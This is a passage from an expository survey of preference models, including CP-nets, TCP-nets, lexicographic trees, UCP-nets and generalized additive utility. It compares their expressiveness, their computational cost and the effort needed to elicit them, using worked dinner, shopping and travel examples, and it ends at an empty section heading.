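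The same gap remains even when the variables are fully ranked by importance. With three independent yes-or-no variables and an importance arc between every two of them, a TCP-net settles 27 of the 28 pairs of outcomes. In the remaining pair, one outcome has the better value on the most important variable, and the other has the better values on the other two. For the shopper with ten such variables, adding all 45 possible arcs raises the share of settled pairs from about one in nine to about two in three. In each pair still unsettled, one outcome is better on some variable, while the other is better on at least two less important ones.

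Brafman and colleagues limited statements of relative importance to pairs of attributes. They believe that people do not find it natural to state the relative importance of three or more, and that allowing such statements would lose much of the computational advantage of using a graph.

### When importance statements contradict each other

An acyclic CP-net is always consistent, but importance arcs can introduce contradictions, even when no loop is visible in the preferences or in the arcs. Brafman and colleagues give an abstract example with three variables, which fits a traveller who prefers British Airways to KLM and business class to economy. He would rather fly at night with British Airways and by day with KLM. On day flights the airline matters more to him than the class, and on night flights the class matters more. Then:

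- British Airways, economy, day ≻ KLM, business, day (by day the airline matters more)
- KLM, business, day ≻ KLM, business, night (with KLM he prefers to fly by day)
- KLM, business, night ≻ British Airways, economy, night (at night the class matters more)
- British Airways, economy, night ≻ British Airways, economy, day (with British Airways he prefers to fly at night)

He would have to prefer the British Airways economy day flight to itself, because the airline affects which time of day he prefers, and the time of day affects how much the airline matters.

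To rule out such cases, Brafman and colleagues draw a second graph. It contains all the arrows of the TCP-net, plus an arrow from each variable in a selector set to both ends of the conditional arc that the set controls. Each combination of values for the selector variables gives every conditional arc a direction, or removes it if the table has no entry for that combination. If the graph has no directed cycle for any combination, the TCP-net is *conditionally acyclic*, and at least one complete strict ranking satisfies it. The traveller's net is not conditionally acyclic, because its second graph has an arrow from airline to time and another back.

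The proof builds a ranking one variable at a time, as for acyclic CP-nets, except that the next variable may differ between groups of outcomes. The order of importance can therefore depend on the values chosen so far.

Testing for conditional acyclicity can be slow, because the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of selector variables. Brafman and colleagues prove that finding a combination that creates a cycle is NP-complete, even if each conditional arc depends on only one variable. But many nets, including the one for the smoker's flight preferences, pass a quick check. If every loop in the second graph contains two arrows that point in opposite directions around the loop, no combination can turn the loop into a cycle.

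### Statements that hold whatever the other values

Nic Wilson's *Extending CP-Nets with Stronger Conditional Preference Statements* (2004) replaces tables and arcs with a single kind of statement: "given *u*, *x* over *x′*, whatever the values of *W*", where *W* is a set of variables. This means that an outcome with *x* is better than one with *x′* if both satisfy *u* and they agree on every other variable outside *W*. A set of these statements is a conditional preference theory.

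If *W* is empty, the statement is an ordinary row of a CP-net. If *W* contains one variable, the statement expresses importance. For example, "round over square, whatever the price" has the same effect as an arc from shape to price. If the importance is conditional, the condition becomes part of *u*. Fargier and Mengin note that translating any TCP-net into such statements takes polynomial time.

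*W* can also contain several variables, so a statement can settle comparisons that importance arcs between pairs of variables leave open. For the shopper with ten yes-or-no variables, "round over square, whatever the other nine" settles 512 × 512 = 262,144 pairs of outcomes, just over half of the total, while the ceteris paribus version settles 512. Fargier and Mengin show how to express the same preference by explicitly listing the changes in the other variables, but with nine of them the list has 3⁹ = 19,683 statements.

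Their main example, which they take from Wilson and extend, is a person planning a holiday. She can go now or next month, to one of three cities, by plane or by car. She makes four statements:

- She would rather go now, whatever the city and the transport.
- All else being equal, she prefers city 3 to city 1 and city 1 to city 2.
- If she goes now, she prefers to fly.
- If she goes next month, she prefers to drive, whatever the city.

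The twelve possible holidays make 66 pairs. A CP-net with the same preferences but without the two "whatever" clauses orders 48 of them, and her statements order 63. The three remaining pairs are all between holidays that start now, where one has the better city and the other the better means of transport. For example, she prefers flying to city 1 over driving to city 3, but she cannot express this with a statement about one variable. Fargier and Mengin therefore allow statements that change several variables at once, such as "if now, city 1 by plane over city 3 by car".

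The diner who wants her wine to match her main course also needs such statements. She might prefer meat with red to fish with white, and both to any mismatch. Fargier and Mengin prove that no set of one-variable statements can represent this kind of ranking, even with "whatever" clauses.

Wilson's statements keep several advantages of CP-nets. He gives simple conditions that guarantee the statements are consistent. When these conditions hold, a program can efficiently find the best outcome and easily produce a complete ranking that agrees with all the statements.

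### Lexicographic trees

A lexicographic preference tree ranks outcomes much as a dictionary orders words. "Azure" comes before "bad" because of the first letter, and the later letters have no effect. In the simplest version of the tree, each node has one variable and a preference table for it. To compare two outcomes, one starts at the root and follows the branch that matches their shared values until reaching a variable on which they differ. The table at that node determines which outcome is preferred, regardless of the rest of the tree.

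If every variable appears on every branch and every preference table is a strict order, the tree gives a complete strict ranking. Comparing two outcomes is quick because it passes through each variable at most once. Counting the outcomes that beat a given one is also easy, so a program could tell a shopper that 37 of the 1,024 tables are better than the one she is looking at.

Trees are more flexible than dictionary order, because different branches can have different tables and even different variables. In the holiday planner's tree, transport comes before city on the branch where she goes next month. If city mattered more to her than transport when she goes now, the other branch could put city first.

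The drawback of a lexicographic tree is that the variable at the root has absolute priority over all the others. If the root is shape and the shopper prefers round, the tree ranks every round table above every square one, whatever their price, wood and height. Each later node likewise has priority over all the variables below it. The tree therefore cannot leave a trade-off open. It ranks an expensive round table above a cheap square one even if the shopper has not decided between them.

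For two yes-or-no variables, lexicographic trees can express the same 16 rankings as TCP-nets. For three variables, they can express 1,536 of the 40,320 possible rankings, compared with 144 for CP-nets. For four variables, they can express about 19 million of the 21 trillion possible rankings, fewer than one in a million.

Lexicographic trees cannot represent some simple rankings. The three-course diner's tables are compatible with two rankings, which differ in whether she prefers meat with vegetable soup and white wine or fish with vegetable soup and red wine. If she prefers the meat dinner, a tree with the main course at the root represents her ranking. If she prefers the fish dinner, no variable can be at the root, because no variable has the same value in all of her four best dinners.

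Fargier and Mengin also consider trees that place several variables at one node. The node's table then ranks combinations of values, so it can express a trade-off between those variables. A tree with every variable at a single node can represent any ranking, but only by listing all the outcomes in order.

### Weights without numbers

In the mid-2010s, Nahla Ben Amor, Didier Dubois and colleagues developed possibilistic preference networks, which attach weights to the values in each row of the tables. The best value in a row has weight 1. Any other value has an unspecified weight between 0 and 1, written as a symbol such as α, and a smaller weight means the value is less satisfactory. Multiplying the weights of an outcome's values gives its degree of satisfaction. One outcome is better than another if its degree is higher for all numbers that the symbols could stand for.

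For the soup-and-wine diner, let α be the weight of vegetable soup, β the weight of red wine with fish soup, and γ the weight of white wine with vegetable soup. The degrees are:

| Dinner | Degree |
|---|---|
| Fish soup, white | 1 |
| Fish soup, red | β |
| Vegetable soup, red | α |
| Vegetable soup, white | αγ |

The first dinner is the best and the fourth is worse than the third, but the rest of the ranking is undetermined until the diner relates the weights to each other. If she adds the constraint α < β, which makes the wrong soup a worse fault than the wrong wine, she gets exactly the ranking of her CP-net. A CP-net always gives parents this priority over children, but here the diner can reject it. If she adds α > β > αγ instead, both well-matched dinners rank above both mismatched ones. With suitable tables and constraints, she can express all 24 strict rankings of the four outcomes.

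A constraint may also involve a product of weights, so it can compare one fault with two combined. For the three-course diner, let α now be the weight of fish as the main course, β the weight of vegetable soup with meat, and γ again the weight of white wine with vegetable soup. The dinner of meat, vegetable soup and white wine has degree βγ, and the dinner of fish, vegetable soup and red wine has degree α. If she prefers the dinner with meat, the network can store this as α < βγ, which a CP-net cannot do.

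Such constraints record strength of preference only in a relative sense. They rank faults, and combinations of faults, by seriousness without measuring how serious any of them is. The constraint α < βγ holds if the weights are 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9, and also if they are 0.4, 0.7 and 0.6. In the first case the wrong main course is far worse than the other two faults together, and in the second it is only slightly worse. The diner's statement fits both cases, and it does not determine which lotteries over dinners she would accept.

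### Expressiveness against the cost of answers

Fargier and Mengin compare languages built from conditional preference statements by which rankings each can express and how much computation it takes to answer questions about them. The table combines some of their results and those of Brafman and colleagues with the count for two yes-or-no variables.

| Language | Strict rankings fixed exactly, out of 24 | Comparing two outcomes | Consistency |
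|---|---|---|---|
| Acyclic CP-nets | 8 | NP-hard in general, polynomial for some simple graphs | guaranteed |
| TCP-nets | 16 | at least as hard as for CP-nets | guaranteed if conditionally acyclic, which is hard to test |
| One-variable statements with "whatever" clauses | 16 | PSPACE-hard | PSPACE-hard to test |
| Statements about several variables | 24 | PSPACE-hard | PSPACE-hard to test |
| Lexicographic trees with one variable per node | 16 | polynomial | easy to test |

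Each of the first four languages can express everything that the languages above it can. Trees do not fit into this sequence because they can fix the shopper's ranking by shape and then price, which a CP-net cannot do, but cannot leave that trade-off open as a CP-net can. One-variable statements can express everything that one-variable trees can, and more. Fargier and Mengin give a complete ranking of eight outcomes that these statements can express but one-variable trees cannot, because no variable has priority throughout and so none could be at the root.

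Trees are the easiest of these languages to use for comparing outcomes, but not for checking whether two descriptions represent the same preferences, which a program may need to do, for instance, after simplifying one of them. This check takes polynomial time for CP-nets, because each net has a standard form that is easy to compute. It is coNP-hard (at least as hard as proving that a logical formula has no solution) for one-variable trees, because the same condition can be written in many ways in their tables.

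Fargier and Mengin also look for a compromise. They take sets of statements that agree with at least one complete tree with at most *k* variables at each node. The statements need not entail the whole tree, so they can leave trade-offs open. Such a set is always consistent, and for a fixed *k* a program can put a list of products in an acceptable order in polynomial time. To order two products, it builds only the branch that leads to the first difference between them. Acyclic CP-nets qualify with *k* = 1, and a larger *k* admits more preferences. But checking whether a set of statements qualifies is coNP-complete.

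Fargier, Mengel and Mengin (2024), in *An extended knowledge compilation map*, added operations such as eliminating a variable, as well as a numerical language, generalized additive utilities. A smaller description may be enough if one needs only the best way to complete a partly specified outcome. Gimenez and Mengin (2023), in *Conditionally Acyclic CO-Networks for Efficient Preferential Optimization*, propose networks that are more concise than lexicographic trees and conditionally acyclic CP-nets but equally expressive for this purpose.

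### "More important" does not mean "this much more important"

When variables have many values, ranking one as more important than another implies extreme trade-offs. Suppose the shopper prefers larger tables to smaller ones and cheaper tables to more expensive ones. If size is more important than price, she must prefer a table 121 centimetres across for 5,000 euros to one 120 centimetres across for 100 euros. If price is more important, she must prefer a table 60 centimetres across for 100 euros to one 200 centimetres across for 101 euros. She probably has neither preference. She might pay 50 euros for ten more centimetres, but not 5,000, so an importance arc in either direction misrepresents her. Without an arc, the network leaves every trade-off between size and price undecided.

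Brafman and colleagues recognise the problem, mentioning a traveller who would accept a worse airline for a better departure time, but only if the airline is still among his favourites. They solve it by merging the two variables into one and ranking the combinations of values. This can express any trade-off, but with 100 sizes and 1,000 prices the shopper would have to rank 100,000 combinations. An exchange rate of five euros per centimetre would generate the same kind of ranking from a single number.

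Even where importance settles every comparison, it does not measure how much better one outcome is than another. The shopper who chooses between two shapes and two prices, and cares more about shape, has the same TCP-net whether her four tables, from best to worst, have utilities of 10, 9, 1 and 0 or of 10, 6, 5 and 0. Suppose she can have the expensive round table for certain, or toss a coin for a cheap table that will be either round or square. With the first set of utilities, the certain table has a utility of 9 and the coin toss an expected utility of 5.5, so she should take the certain table. With the second set, the figures are 6 and 7.5, so she should toss the coin.

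## Adding numbers: UCP-nets and generalized additive utility

The soup-and-wine diner's tables fix a complete ranking of her four dinners, but not her choices between lotteries. Both of these sets of utilities fit her tables:

| Dinner | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Fish soup, white | 10 | 10 |
| Fish soup, red | 9 | 2 |
| Vegetable soup, red | 1 | 1 |
| Vegetable soup, white | 0 | 0 |

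Suppose she can have fish soup with red wine for certain, or toss a coin for either the best dinner or the worst. The coin toss has an expected utility of 5 under both sets. The certain dinner has a utility of 9 under the first set, so she should take it, but a utility of 2 under the second, so she should toss the coin. A CP-net represents both sets of utilities in the same way.

A complete ranking of dinners settles a choice between two lotteries only if one lottery is at least as likely as the other to yield any given dinner or a better one. For example, every diner with these tables prefers a 60 per cent chance of the best dinner to a 50 per cent chance, if she gets the worst dinner otherwise. For other gambles, we need to know how much more she likes one dinner than another. We also need to know this when preferences change, to tell which of two conflicting preferences is weaker.

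### Sums of local terms

The direct remedy is to give every outcome its own utility. With ten yes-or-no variables, that means 1,024 numbers, or 1,022 once we choose a zero point and a unit. Bacchus and Grove (1995), in *Graphical models for preference and utility*, call this the "too many numbers!" criticism and note that probability theory faces it too. Bayesian networks had largely overcome it for probabilities by using independence to build a large distribution out of small tables. Bacchus and Grove wanted to do the same for utilities.

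The simplest kind of independence makes utility additive, so each variable contributes a fixed amount whatever the values of the others. Ten yes-or-no variables then need only nine numbers once the zero point and unit are chosen. This is too rigid for the diner, because the value of white wine depends on her soup. Additivity can fail even when no preference reverses. Bacchus and Grove describe an agent who assigns a utility of 5 to being healthy and wealthy, 2 to being only healthy, 1 to being only wealthy and 0 to being neither. This agent always prefers health to sickness and wealth to poverty, but health adds 4 if the agent is wealthy and only 2 if it is poor.

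Lotteries show the difference. If one fair coin decides the agent's health and another its wealth, the expected utility is (5 + 2 + 1 + 0) / 4 = 2. If a single coin decides both, so that the agent gets both or neither, the expected utility is (5 + 0) / 2 = 2.5. Each lottery gives a one-half chance of health and a one-half chance of wealth. An additive function would have to assign both lotteries the same expected utility, because the value it gives to health doesn't depend on wealth.

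Generalized additive utility allows such interactions, but only within chosen groups of variables. Each group has its own term, the groups may overlap, and the utility of an outcome is the sum of the terms. *On the decomposition of Generalized Additive Independence models* (2016) traces the formula to work by Peter Fishburn in 1967 and by Bacchus and Grove. For the three-course diner it might be:

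*u*(main course, soup, wine) = *f*(main course, soup) + *g*(soup, wine)

Soup appears in both terms because the soup has to suit the main course and the wine has to suit the soup. No term contains both the main course and the wine.

Bacchus and Grove prove that a utility function has this form exactly when the agent is indifferent between any two lotteries that give the same probabilities to every combination of values within each group. For example, the diner might be certain to get fish soup, with a coin toss deciding her main course and wine. In one lottery, heads brings meat with white wine and tails brings fish with red. In the other, heads brings meat with red and tails brings fish with white. Both lotteries give her fish soup with an even chance of each main course and an even chance of each wine, so the formula requires her to be indifferent between them. If she cares whether the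 wine suits the main course, she will prefer one of the lotteries, and her utility function needs a term that contains both wine and main course.

The saving depends on how small the groups are. If ten yes-or-no variables form a chain, and each group contains two neighbours, 18 numbers are enough instead of 1,022. Expected utilities are also easier to compute, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values. The calculation requires only the probabilities of the combinations within each group, not of all 1,024 outcomes.

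To find the groups, we can check two variables at a time and link them if, with all the other variables fixed, the agent cares whether they vary together. Bacchus and Grove show that the utility function then splits into one term for each largest possible set of variables that are all linked to each other. This procedure can miss some structure. If a utility function has three terms, one for each pair of three variables, then all three variables are linked and the procedure puts them in a single group. If each variable has ten values, that group needs a table of 1,000 entries, although three tables of 100 would be enough. Bacchus and Grove think it is probably unreasonable to look directly for the general condition that allows such a split, so in practice some tables may be larger than necessary.

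*On the decomposition of Generalized Additive Independence models* assumes that the preferred value of one attribute never depends on the others, which excludes the dependences that motivate CP-nets. It takes this to be true of most decision problems, but no count of real problems supports that claim, and the wine example it mentions is an exception. The agent in the health and wealth example satisfies the assumption and still does not have an additive utility function, so overlapping terms are useful even to someone who thinks that conditional preferences are rare.

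The overlap also makes the terms hard to interpret. If we add 3 to *f* for every dinner with fish soup and subtract 3 from *g* for the same dinners, the utility of every dinner is unchanged. So the value *f* gives to fish soup is arbitrary, and asking the diner for that number makes no sense until we fix a convention.

### UCP-nets

*UCP-Networks* (Boutilier, Bacchus and Brafman, 2001) combined generalized additive utility with CP-nets. A UCP-net has the same kind of graph as an acyclic CP-net, but its tables contain numbers. Each variable contributes one term, which depends on its value and its parents' values, and the utility of an outcome is the sum of these terms.

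The numbers must also respect the graph, so the diner must still prefer fish soup, whatever the wine, once we have counted the wine term. Not every set of numbers satisfies this. Suppose that fish soup is worth 5 and vegetable soup 0, and that a wine that suits the soup is worth some further amount:

| Dinner | Matching wine worth 2 | Matching wine worth 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Fish soup, white | 5 + 2 = 7 | 5 + 6 = 11 |
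| Fish soup, red | 5 + 0 = 5 | 5 + 0 = 5 |
| Vegetable soup, red | 0 + 2 = 2 | 0 + 6 = 6 |
| Vegetable soup, white | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |

The first column has the same order as the CP-net. The second ranks vegetable soup with red wine above fish soup with red wine, which is the opposite of the CP-net's order. If the waiter has already poured the red, switching from vegetable soup to fish soup gains her 5 and loses her 6.

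Boutilier, Bacchus and Brafman give a simple test, and passing it guarantees the right order. For each variable, the smallest difference that a change in its value can make to its own term must be at least as large as the sum of the largest such differences in its children's terms. With matching wine worth 2, the net passes because 5 is larger than 2. With matching wine worth 6, it fails. With matching wine worth exactly 5, it passes, but the two dinners with red wine tie, so a strict preference for fish soup requires the soup's effect to be strictly larger than the wine's.

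A variable must outweigh its children combined. Suppose the soup also determines which bread the diner prefers, and that matching wine and matching bread are worth 3 each. If fish soup is worth 5 and vegetable soup 0, fish soup outweighs either match alone but not both. When the wine and bread both match vegetable soup, vegetable soup has a total utility of 6 and fish soup 5.

A net can fail this test and still be a valid UCP-net. For example, we can produce the second set of utilities at the start of the section, 10, 2, 1 and 0, by making fish soup worth 2, white wine with fish soup worth 8 and red wine with vegetable soup worth 1. The net fails the test because 2 is less than 8, but the utilities still give the order in the CP-net. The 8 points for white wine come only with fish soup, so they never count in favor of vegetable soup. By choosing fish soup, she can lose only the 1 point for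 red wine with vegetable soup, which is less than the 2 points she gains from the fish soup itself.

Suppose a variable's own term favours *x* over *x′*. The exact condition requires that, for every combination of values of the variable's children and their other parents, the gain from having *x* is at least as large as the total loss in the children's terms. Boutilier, Bacchus and Brafman prove that numbers on an acyclic graph form a UCP-net exactly when every variable satisfies this condition. The simple test is fast, but checking the exact condition can take time exponential in the number of variables around each node.

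In return for these restrictions, a UCP-net makes two tasks easy that are hard for one or the other of its ancestors:

| Representation | Comparing two outcomes | Finding the best outcome | Settles choices between lotteries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acyclic CP-net | may need a long search | one pass from parents to children | only a few |
| Generalized additive utility | add up the terms | may take exponential time | yes |
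| UCP-net | add up the terms | one pass from parents to children | yes |

The variables near the top of the graph usually matter most, and this can shorten calculations with uncertain outcomes. Suppose the diner, for whom fish soup is worth 5 and matching wine 2, is choosing between two restaurants. The first serves fish soup on 90 per cent of evenings and the second on 40 per cent. The soup alone gives them expected utilities of 4.5 and 2. The first restaurant therefore leads by 2.5, and the wine can't change the difference by more than 2, so she can choose the first without considering the wine. Boutilier, Bacchus and Brafman propose a procedure that adds the terms from the top down and stops as soon as one option has a lead that the remaining terms can't overturn. They had not yet tested how much time this saves.

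### When the child matters more than its parent

No UCP-net with separate variables for soup and wine can represent the diner whose matching wine is worth 6. She prefers white wine with fish soup and red with vegetable soup, and she also prefers fish soup with white wine and vegetable soup with red. Each variable would therefore have to be a parent of the other, which a UCP-net does not allow. Generalized additive utility can represent her because her utilities are still the sum of a term for soup and a term for soup and wine together, but it does not guarantee that soup takes priority over wine.

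Boutilier, Bacchus and Brafman give an abstract example whose four utilities would fit a diner who wants her wine to match her main course. Meat with red wine is worth 9, meat with white 1, fish with red 2 and fish with white 8. As with a CP-net, one can merge the two variables or allow cycles, but some utility functions have no UCP-net even with cycles.

With the looser form, the quick way to find the best dinner no longer always works. Suppose that matching wine is worth 6 with fish soup but 12 with vegetable soup. A program that chooses the soup first would pick fish soup, because it is worth 5 more in its own term, and then add white wine for a total of 11. It would miss vegetable soup with red wine, which is worth 12. The better dinner is easy to find with two variables, but with many the program may have to search through a large number of combinations.

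Brafman and Engel (2009), in *Directional decomposition of multiattribute utility functions*, observed that no compact representation of utility had been as successful as Bayesian networks are for probability. They proposed a directed representation that measures utility from reference values. If red is the reference wine for the diner whose matching wine is worth 6, the soup term is 5 for fish soup and 6 for vegetable soup, which are the utilities of the two dinners with red. Switching to white adds 6 if she has fish soup and subtracts 6 if she has vegetable soup. The sums reproduce all four utilities, and every term has a definite meaning because it is a difference from a specific dinner. The wine can matter more than the soup. But the soup term no longer shows which soup is better, since it is higher for vegetable soup although the best dinner has fish soup.

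### Building numbers from a CP-net

If a person has supplied only ordinal preferences, a program can still produce numbers that agree with them. *Utility Functions for Ceteris Paribus Preferences* (McGeachie and Doyle, 2002) describes four ways to do this. Each begins with a graph in which an arrow runs from one outcome to another if the person's statements directly rank the first above the second. One method scores an outcome by the length of the longest chain of arrows starting at it. Another counts all the outcomes that can be reached from it by following arrows. A third subtracts the length of the longest chain ending at the outcome from the length of the longest chain in the whole graph. The last lists all the outcomes in an order consistent with the arrows and scores each by its position.

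They apply all four to an example with seven outcomes. The stated preferences are 1 ≻ 2, 3 ≻ 4, 4 ≻ 5 and 4 ≻ 6, and nobody has said anything about outcome 7. Three of the outcomes receive these scores:

| Outcome | Longest chain down | Number of outcomes below | Longest chain in the graph minus longest chain above | Position in one list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
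| 7 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

All four methods respect every stated preference. But outcome 1 is worse than outcome 3 under the first two, equal to it under the third and better under the fourth. Outcome 7 has the lowest score under the first method and ties for the highest under the third. McGeachie and Doyle write that the stated preferences do not relate these outcomes, "so we may order them as convenient".

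Even when the order is complete, the distances between the numbers are arbitrary. For the soup-and-wine diner, all four methods give 3, 2, 1 and 0. These equal steps come from counting arrows and don't measure how strongly she prefers one dinner to another. On these numbers, an even chance of the best or the worst dinner is worth 1.5 and fish soup with red is worth 2, so a program would advise her to take the fish soup with red. This advice is right if her utilities are 10, 9, 1 and 0, but wrong if they are 10, 2, 1 and 0.

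McGeachie and Doyle call their functions ordinal, and an ordinal function is enough for comparing outcomes quickly. Their companion paper, *Efficient Utility Functions for Ceteris Paribus Preferences* (2002), gives a more ambitious reason for wanting numbers. It points out that automated decision methods must repeatedly compute the expected utilities of actions, which purely logical statements do not allow. These functions make the computation possible, but the result depends on differences between utility values that the person never supplied.

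The companion paper is mainly about speed. The graph of outcomes can be enormous, since a dictionary-like ranking needs only one rule per variable but creates a chain through every outcome. McGeachie and Doyle therefore look for groups of variables whose preferences do not depend on the other groups, build a small utility function for each group, and take a weighted sum of these functions. They express the stated preferences as inequalities, and any weights that satisfy them are acceptable. For the table shopper, any positive weights for shape and price satisfy them. The larger weight determines whether the expensive round table or the cheap square one ranks higher, and equal weights make them tie.

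*Reasoning about soft constraints and conditional preferences* (Domshlak, Rossi and colleagues, 2003) translates a customer's CP-net into numerical penalties so that one program can handle both the customer's conditional preferences and the manufacturer's rules. When a customer configures a product, these rules cover which components fit together and how long they take to supply. Programs for solving soft constraints can handle such rules, and because soft constraints penalize undesirable combinations instead of forbidding them, they can also represent the customer's preferences.

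A variable without children gets a weight of 1. Any other variable gets the sum, over its children, of each child's weight multiplied by the number of values the child can take. When every variable has two values, an outcome's total penalty is the sum of the weights of the variables that take the worse value given their parents' values. The three-course diner's weights are 1 for wine, 2 for soup and 4 for the main course. If each variable has a limited number of parents, a program can find the weights in polynomial time and compare any two outcomes in time proportional to the number of variables. Domshlak and colleagues prove that the penalties preserve every preference the CP-net entails.

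The penalties also rank or tie every pair that the CP-net leaves open. In the three-course diner's one open pair, meat with vegetable soup and white wine has a penalty of 2 + 1 = 3, and fish with vegetable soup and red wine has a penalty of 4, so the meat dinner wins. But this result depends on the doubling rule. All three of these sets of weights preserve everything that her tables entail:

| Weights for main course, soup and wine | Meat, vegetable soup, white | Fish, vegetable soup, red | Result |
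|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 2, 1 | 3 | 4 | meat dinner better |
| 3, 2, 1 | 3 | 3 | tie |
| 5, 4, 3 | 7 | 5 | fish dinner better |

Domshlak and colleagues present their penalty method as an approximation. They also describe a second scheme that ranks outcomes the way words are ordered in a dictionary, so two different outcomes never tie. For the man choosing an evening outfit, the penalties make jacket and trousers equally important. With the same shirt, a black jacket with white trousers therefore ties with a white jacket and black trousers, although the two outfits are incomparable. Under the dictionary scheme, the preferred outfit depends on whether the program lists the jacket or the trousers first. Domshlak and colleagues suggest that a tie may be more reasonable, because it leaves the choice to the user. That seems right, but a tie still means indifference, which the user never expressed.

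A number built from a CP-net is therefore safe to use only for conclusions that hold under every set of numbers compatible with the network. Any further conclusion requires more information from the person.

### The cost of asking

Boutilier and colleagues designed CP-nets partly because they doubted that ordinary users could supply utility functions. Domshlak and colleagues point out that people find it easy to say they prefer red wine to white, but much less natural to say that red wine has a preference of 0.7 and white wine 0.4. Anyone who gives such numbers must also take care to keep them consistent with all the others.

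We can estimate the extra work for ten yes-or-no variables in a chain, each the parent of the next. The CP-net has 19 rows, so the person answers 19 simple questions. A UCP-net with the same graph needs 18 numbers, but each number takes several questions. If she compares an outcome with lotteries, as the diner did with meat, and each answer halves the range, seven answers locate the number to within one per cent of the scale. The UCP-net therefore takes 126 questions about lotteries, compared with 19 about plain preferences for the CP-net.

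So structure removes the need for most of the numbers, but the rest still take a lot of effort to elicit. Bacchus and Grove are optimistic about identifying the structure, because judgements of independence are judgements about relevance, and they think people are fairly good at these. Boutilier and colleagues mention that in some engineering design problems it is common to assume an additive function and ask users for the weights. So some people do supply numbers as part of their work, although this is little evidence of how a diner or a shopper would manage.

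A better reply to the objection is that a decision rarely depends on exact numbers. Boutilier, Bacchus and Brafman suggest that a program start with very loose bounds on the weights and tighten them only as far as the decision requires. They measure progress by regret, the expected utility a person loses by taking one option when another would have been better. The program works out the largest regret possible for each option, given what it knows, and recommends the option whose maximum is smallest.

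The diner's coin toss shows how this works. Let the best dinner be worth 10 and the worst 0, and suppose the value of fish soup with red wine is unknown. If it is close to 0, choosing that dinner for certain loses her almost 5 compared with the coin toss. If it is close to 10, tossing the coin loses her almost 5. Now suppose she says she would take fish soup with red over a 40 per cent chance of the best dinner and a 60 per cent chance of the worst. The dinner is then worth at least 4, so choosing it can lose her at most 1, while tossing the coin can still lose her almost 5. If she accepts a possible loss of 1, the program can recommend the certain dinner after this single yes-or-no question, without finding its exact value.

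In such a small case the program could just ask her to choose, but the method is meant for decisions with many possible outcomes, where she could not easily judge the options as a whole. Each answer adds a linear inequality to those the program already has, including the ones that make every parent dominate its children. The program uses standard linear programming to find the largest possible regret for each option. From a list of possible questions, it picks the one whose least helpful answer would reduce the regret most. It stops when the regret is small enough, or when no remaining question is worth the trouble to the user.

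Boutilier, Bacchus and Brafman point out some weaknesses. The program looks only one question ahead, so it can miss two questions that are useful together but not separately. Judging a question by its least helpful answer may be too pessimistic. All the answers also have to fit a single utility function, so if the diner contradicts herself, no weights satisfy all the inequalities, and the program has to find out which answer she would take back.

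Boutilier, Bacchus and Brafman proposed UCP-nets without testing them on real users. They were still implementing the procedure, and wrote that only practical experience and empirical studies could show how effective UCP-nets are. They expected people to supply the graph and the values within each row easily, but to find it harder to weigh one variable against another. For the shopper, the hard question would be how many euros a round table is worth.

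## Why a CP-net cannot tell an end from a means

A shopper can say how many euros a round table is worth to her without saying why she wants one, and the reason matters when circumstances change. Ann and Ben both prefer the car to the bus when they go shopping. Ann enjoys driving. Ben does not care how he travels, but he thinks the car is more likely to get him to the shops before they close. One Saturday they hear that the car parks in town are full. Ben now has a reason to prefer the bus. Ann still enjoys driving just as much, but she may take the bus today if she badly needs groceries.

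A CP-net for either of them has one variable for the errand and one for transport, with an arrow from errand to transport. The transport table ranks car above bus in the row for shopping. "Shopping" here means setting out to shop, whether or not the person gets there in time.

### Identical tables

The example supports the following argument:

1. Ann's CP-net and Ben's CP-net have the same variables, arrows and tables.
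2. Whatever follows from a CP-net alone follows from its variables, arrows and tables.
3. The news about the car parks gives Ben a reason to give up his preference for the car, but gives Ann no such reason.
4. So nothing that follows from the CP-net alone can correctly predict how both of them will respond.

The argument only needs Ann and Ben to respond differently to some piece of news. It still holds even if, contrary to the third premise, circling a full car park would spoil the drive for Ann too.

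The second premise holds for any kind of description. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves a version of it for numerical goals, showing that if two goals produce the same data, they also agree on everything that one can compute from the data. So if Ann and Ben will react differently, no algorithm can work out the difference from a description that fits them equally well, and the description has to contain more.

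The car park example comes from Cadilhac and colleagues, who build their theory of preference change on CP-nets but acknowledge that CP-nets "don't distinguish intrinsic from extrinsic preferences". Their rule for revising instrumental preferences therefore describes only what normally happens, and allows a person to keep the old preference.

One could add a variable for whether the car parks are full and make it a parent of transport. Ben's table would then rank the bus first when they are full, and Ann's would not. This works only for conditions that somebody thought of in advance. A flat tyre, a closed road or a fuel shortage could also change Ben's mind, and each added condition would double the length of the table. Cadilhac and colleagues consider attaching an unspecified context to every preference instead, but they know of no plausible and efficient way to relate the contexts to one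 another.

The longer table would not show the reason for Ben's preferences either. Someone who hates the traffic around a full car park would have the same two rows in her table. If a friend reserves a parking space for each of them, only Ben will go back to preferring the car.

### What an arrow means

For Boutilier and colleagues, an arrow means only that one preference depends on another, so it does not show whether one thing is a means to another. Ben's arrow runs from errand to transport, and he wants the car for the sake of the errand. The diner's net has an arrow from soup to wine, but neither fish soup nor white wine helps her get the other.

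An example from Cadilhac and colleagues gives an arrow that does link an end to a means. A smoker wants a peaceful life more than she wants to smoke, and she believes that her friends will nag her if she smokes. Given peace, she prefers not to smoke. If her friends are going to nag her anyway, she would rather have the cigarette. Her tables have exactly the same form as those of the soup-and-wine diner:

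| | Diner | Smoker |
|---|---|---|
| Parent | fish soup ≻ vegetable soup | peace ≻ nagging |
| Child, if the parent has its better value | white ≻ red | not smoking ≻ smoking |
| Child, if the parent has its worse value | red ≻ white | smoking ≻ not smoking |

If we replace the names of the variables and values with letters, the two nets are the same. But the smoker gives up cigarettes to have peace, while the diner chooses a wine that goes with her soup. We can tell the two cases apart only because we already know something about smoking, nagging and food.

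Cadilhac and colleagues treat a parent variable as a possible goal when they revise instrumental preferences. Their rule also uses the person's beliefs about whether an option would help achieve the goal, so that wine is not treated as a means to soup. Those beliefs are not part of the CP-net.

A variable without parents need not be an end. A man who prefers to carry an umbrella whatever else he does has an unconditional preference, but he may carry it only to stay dry.

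### Why utilities do not settle it

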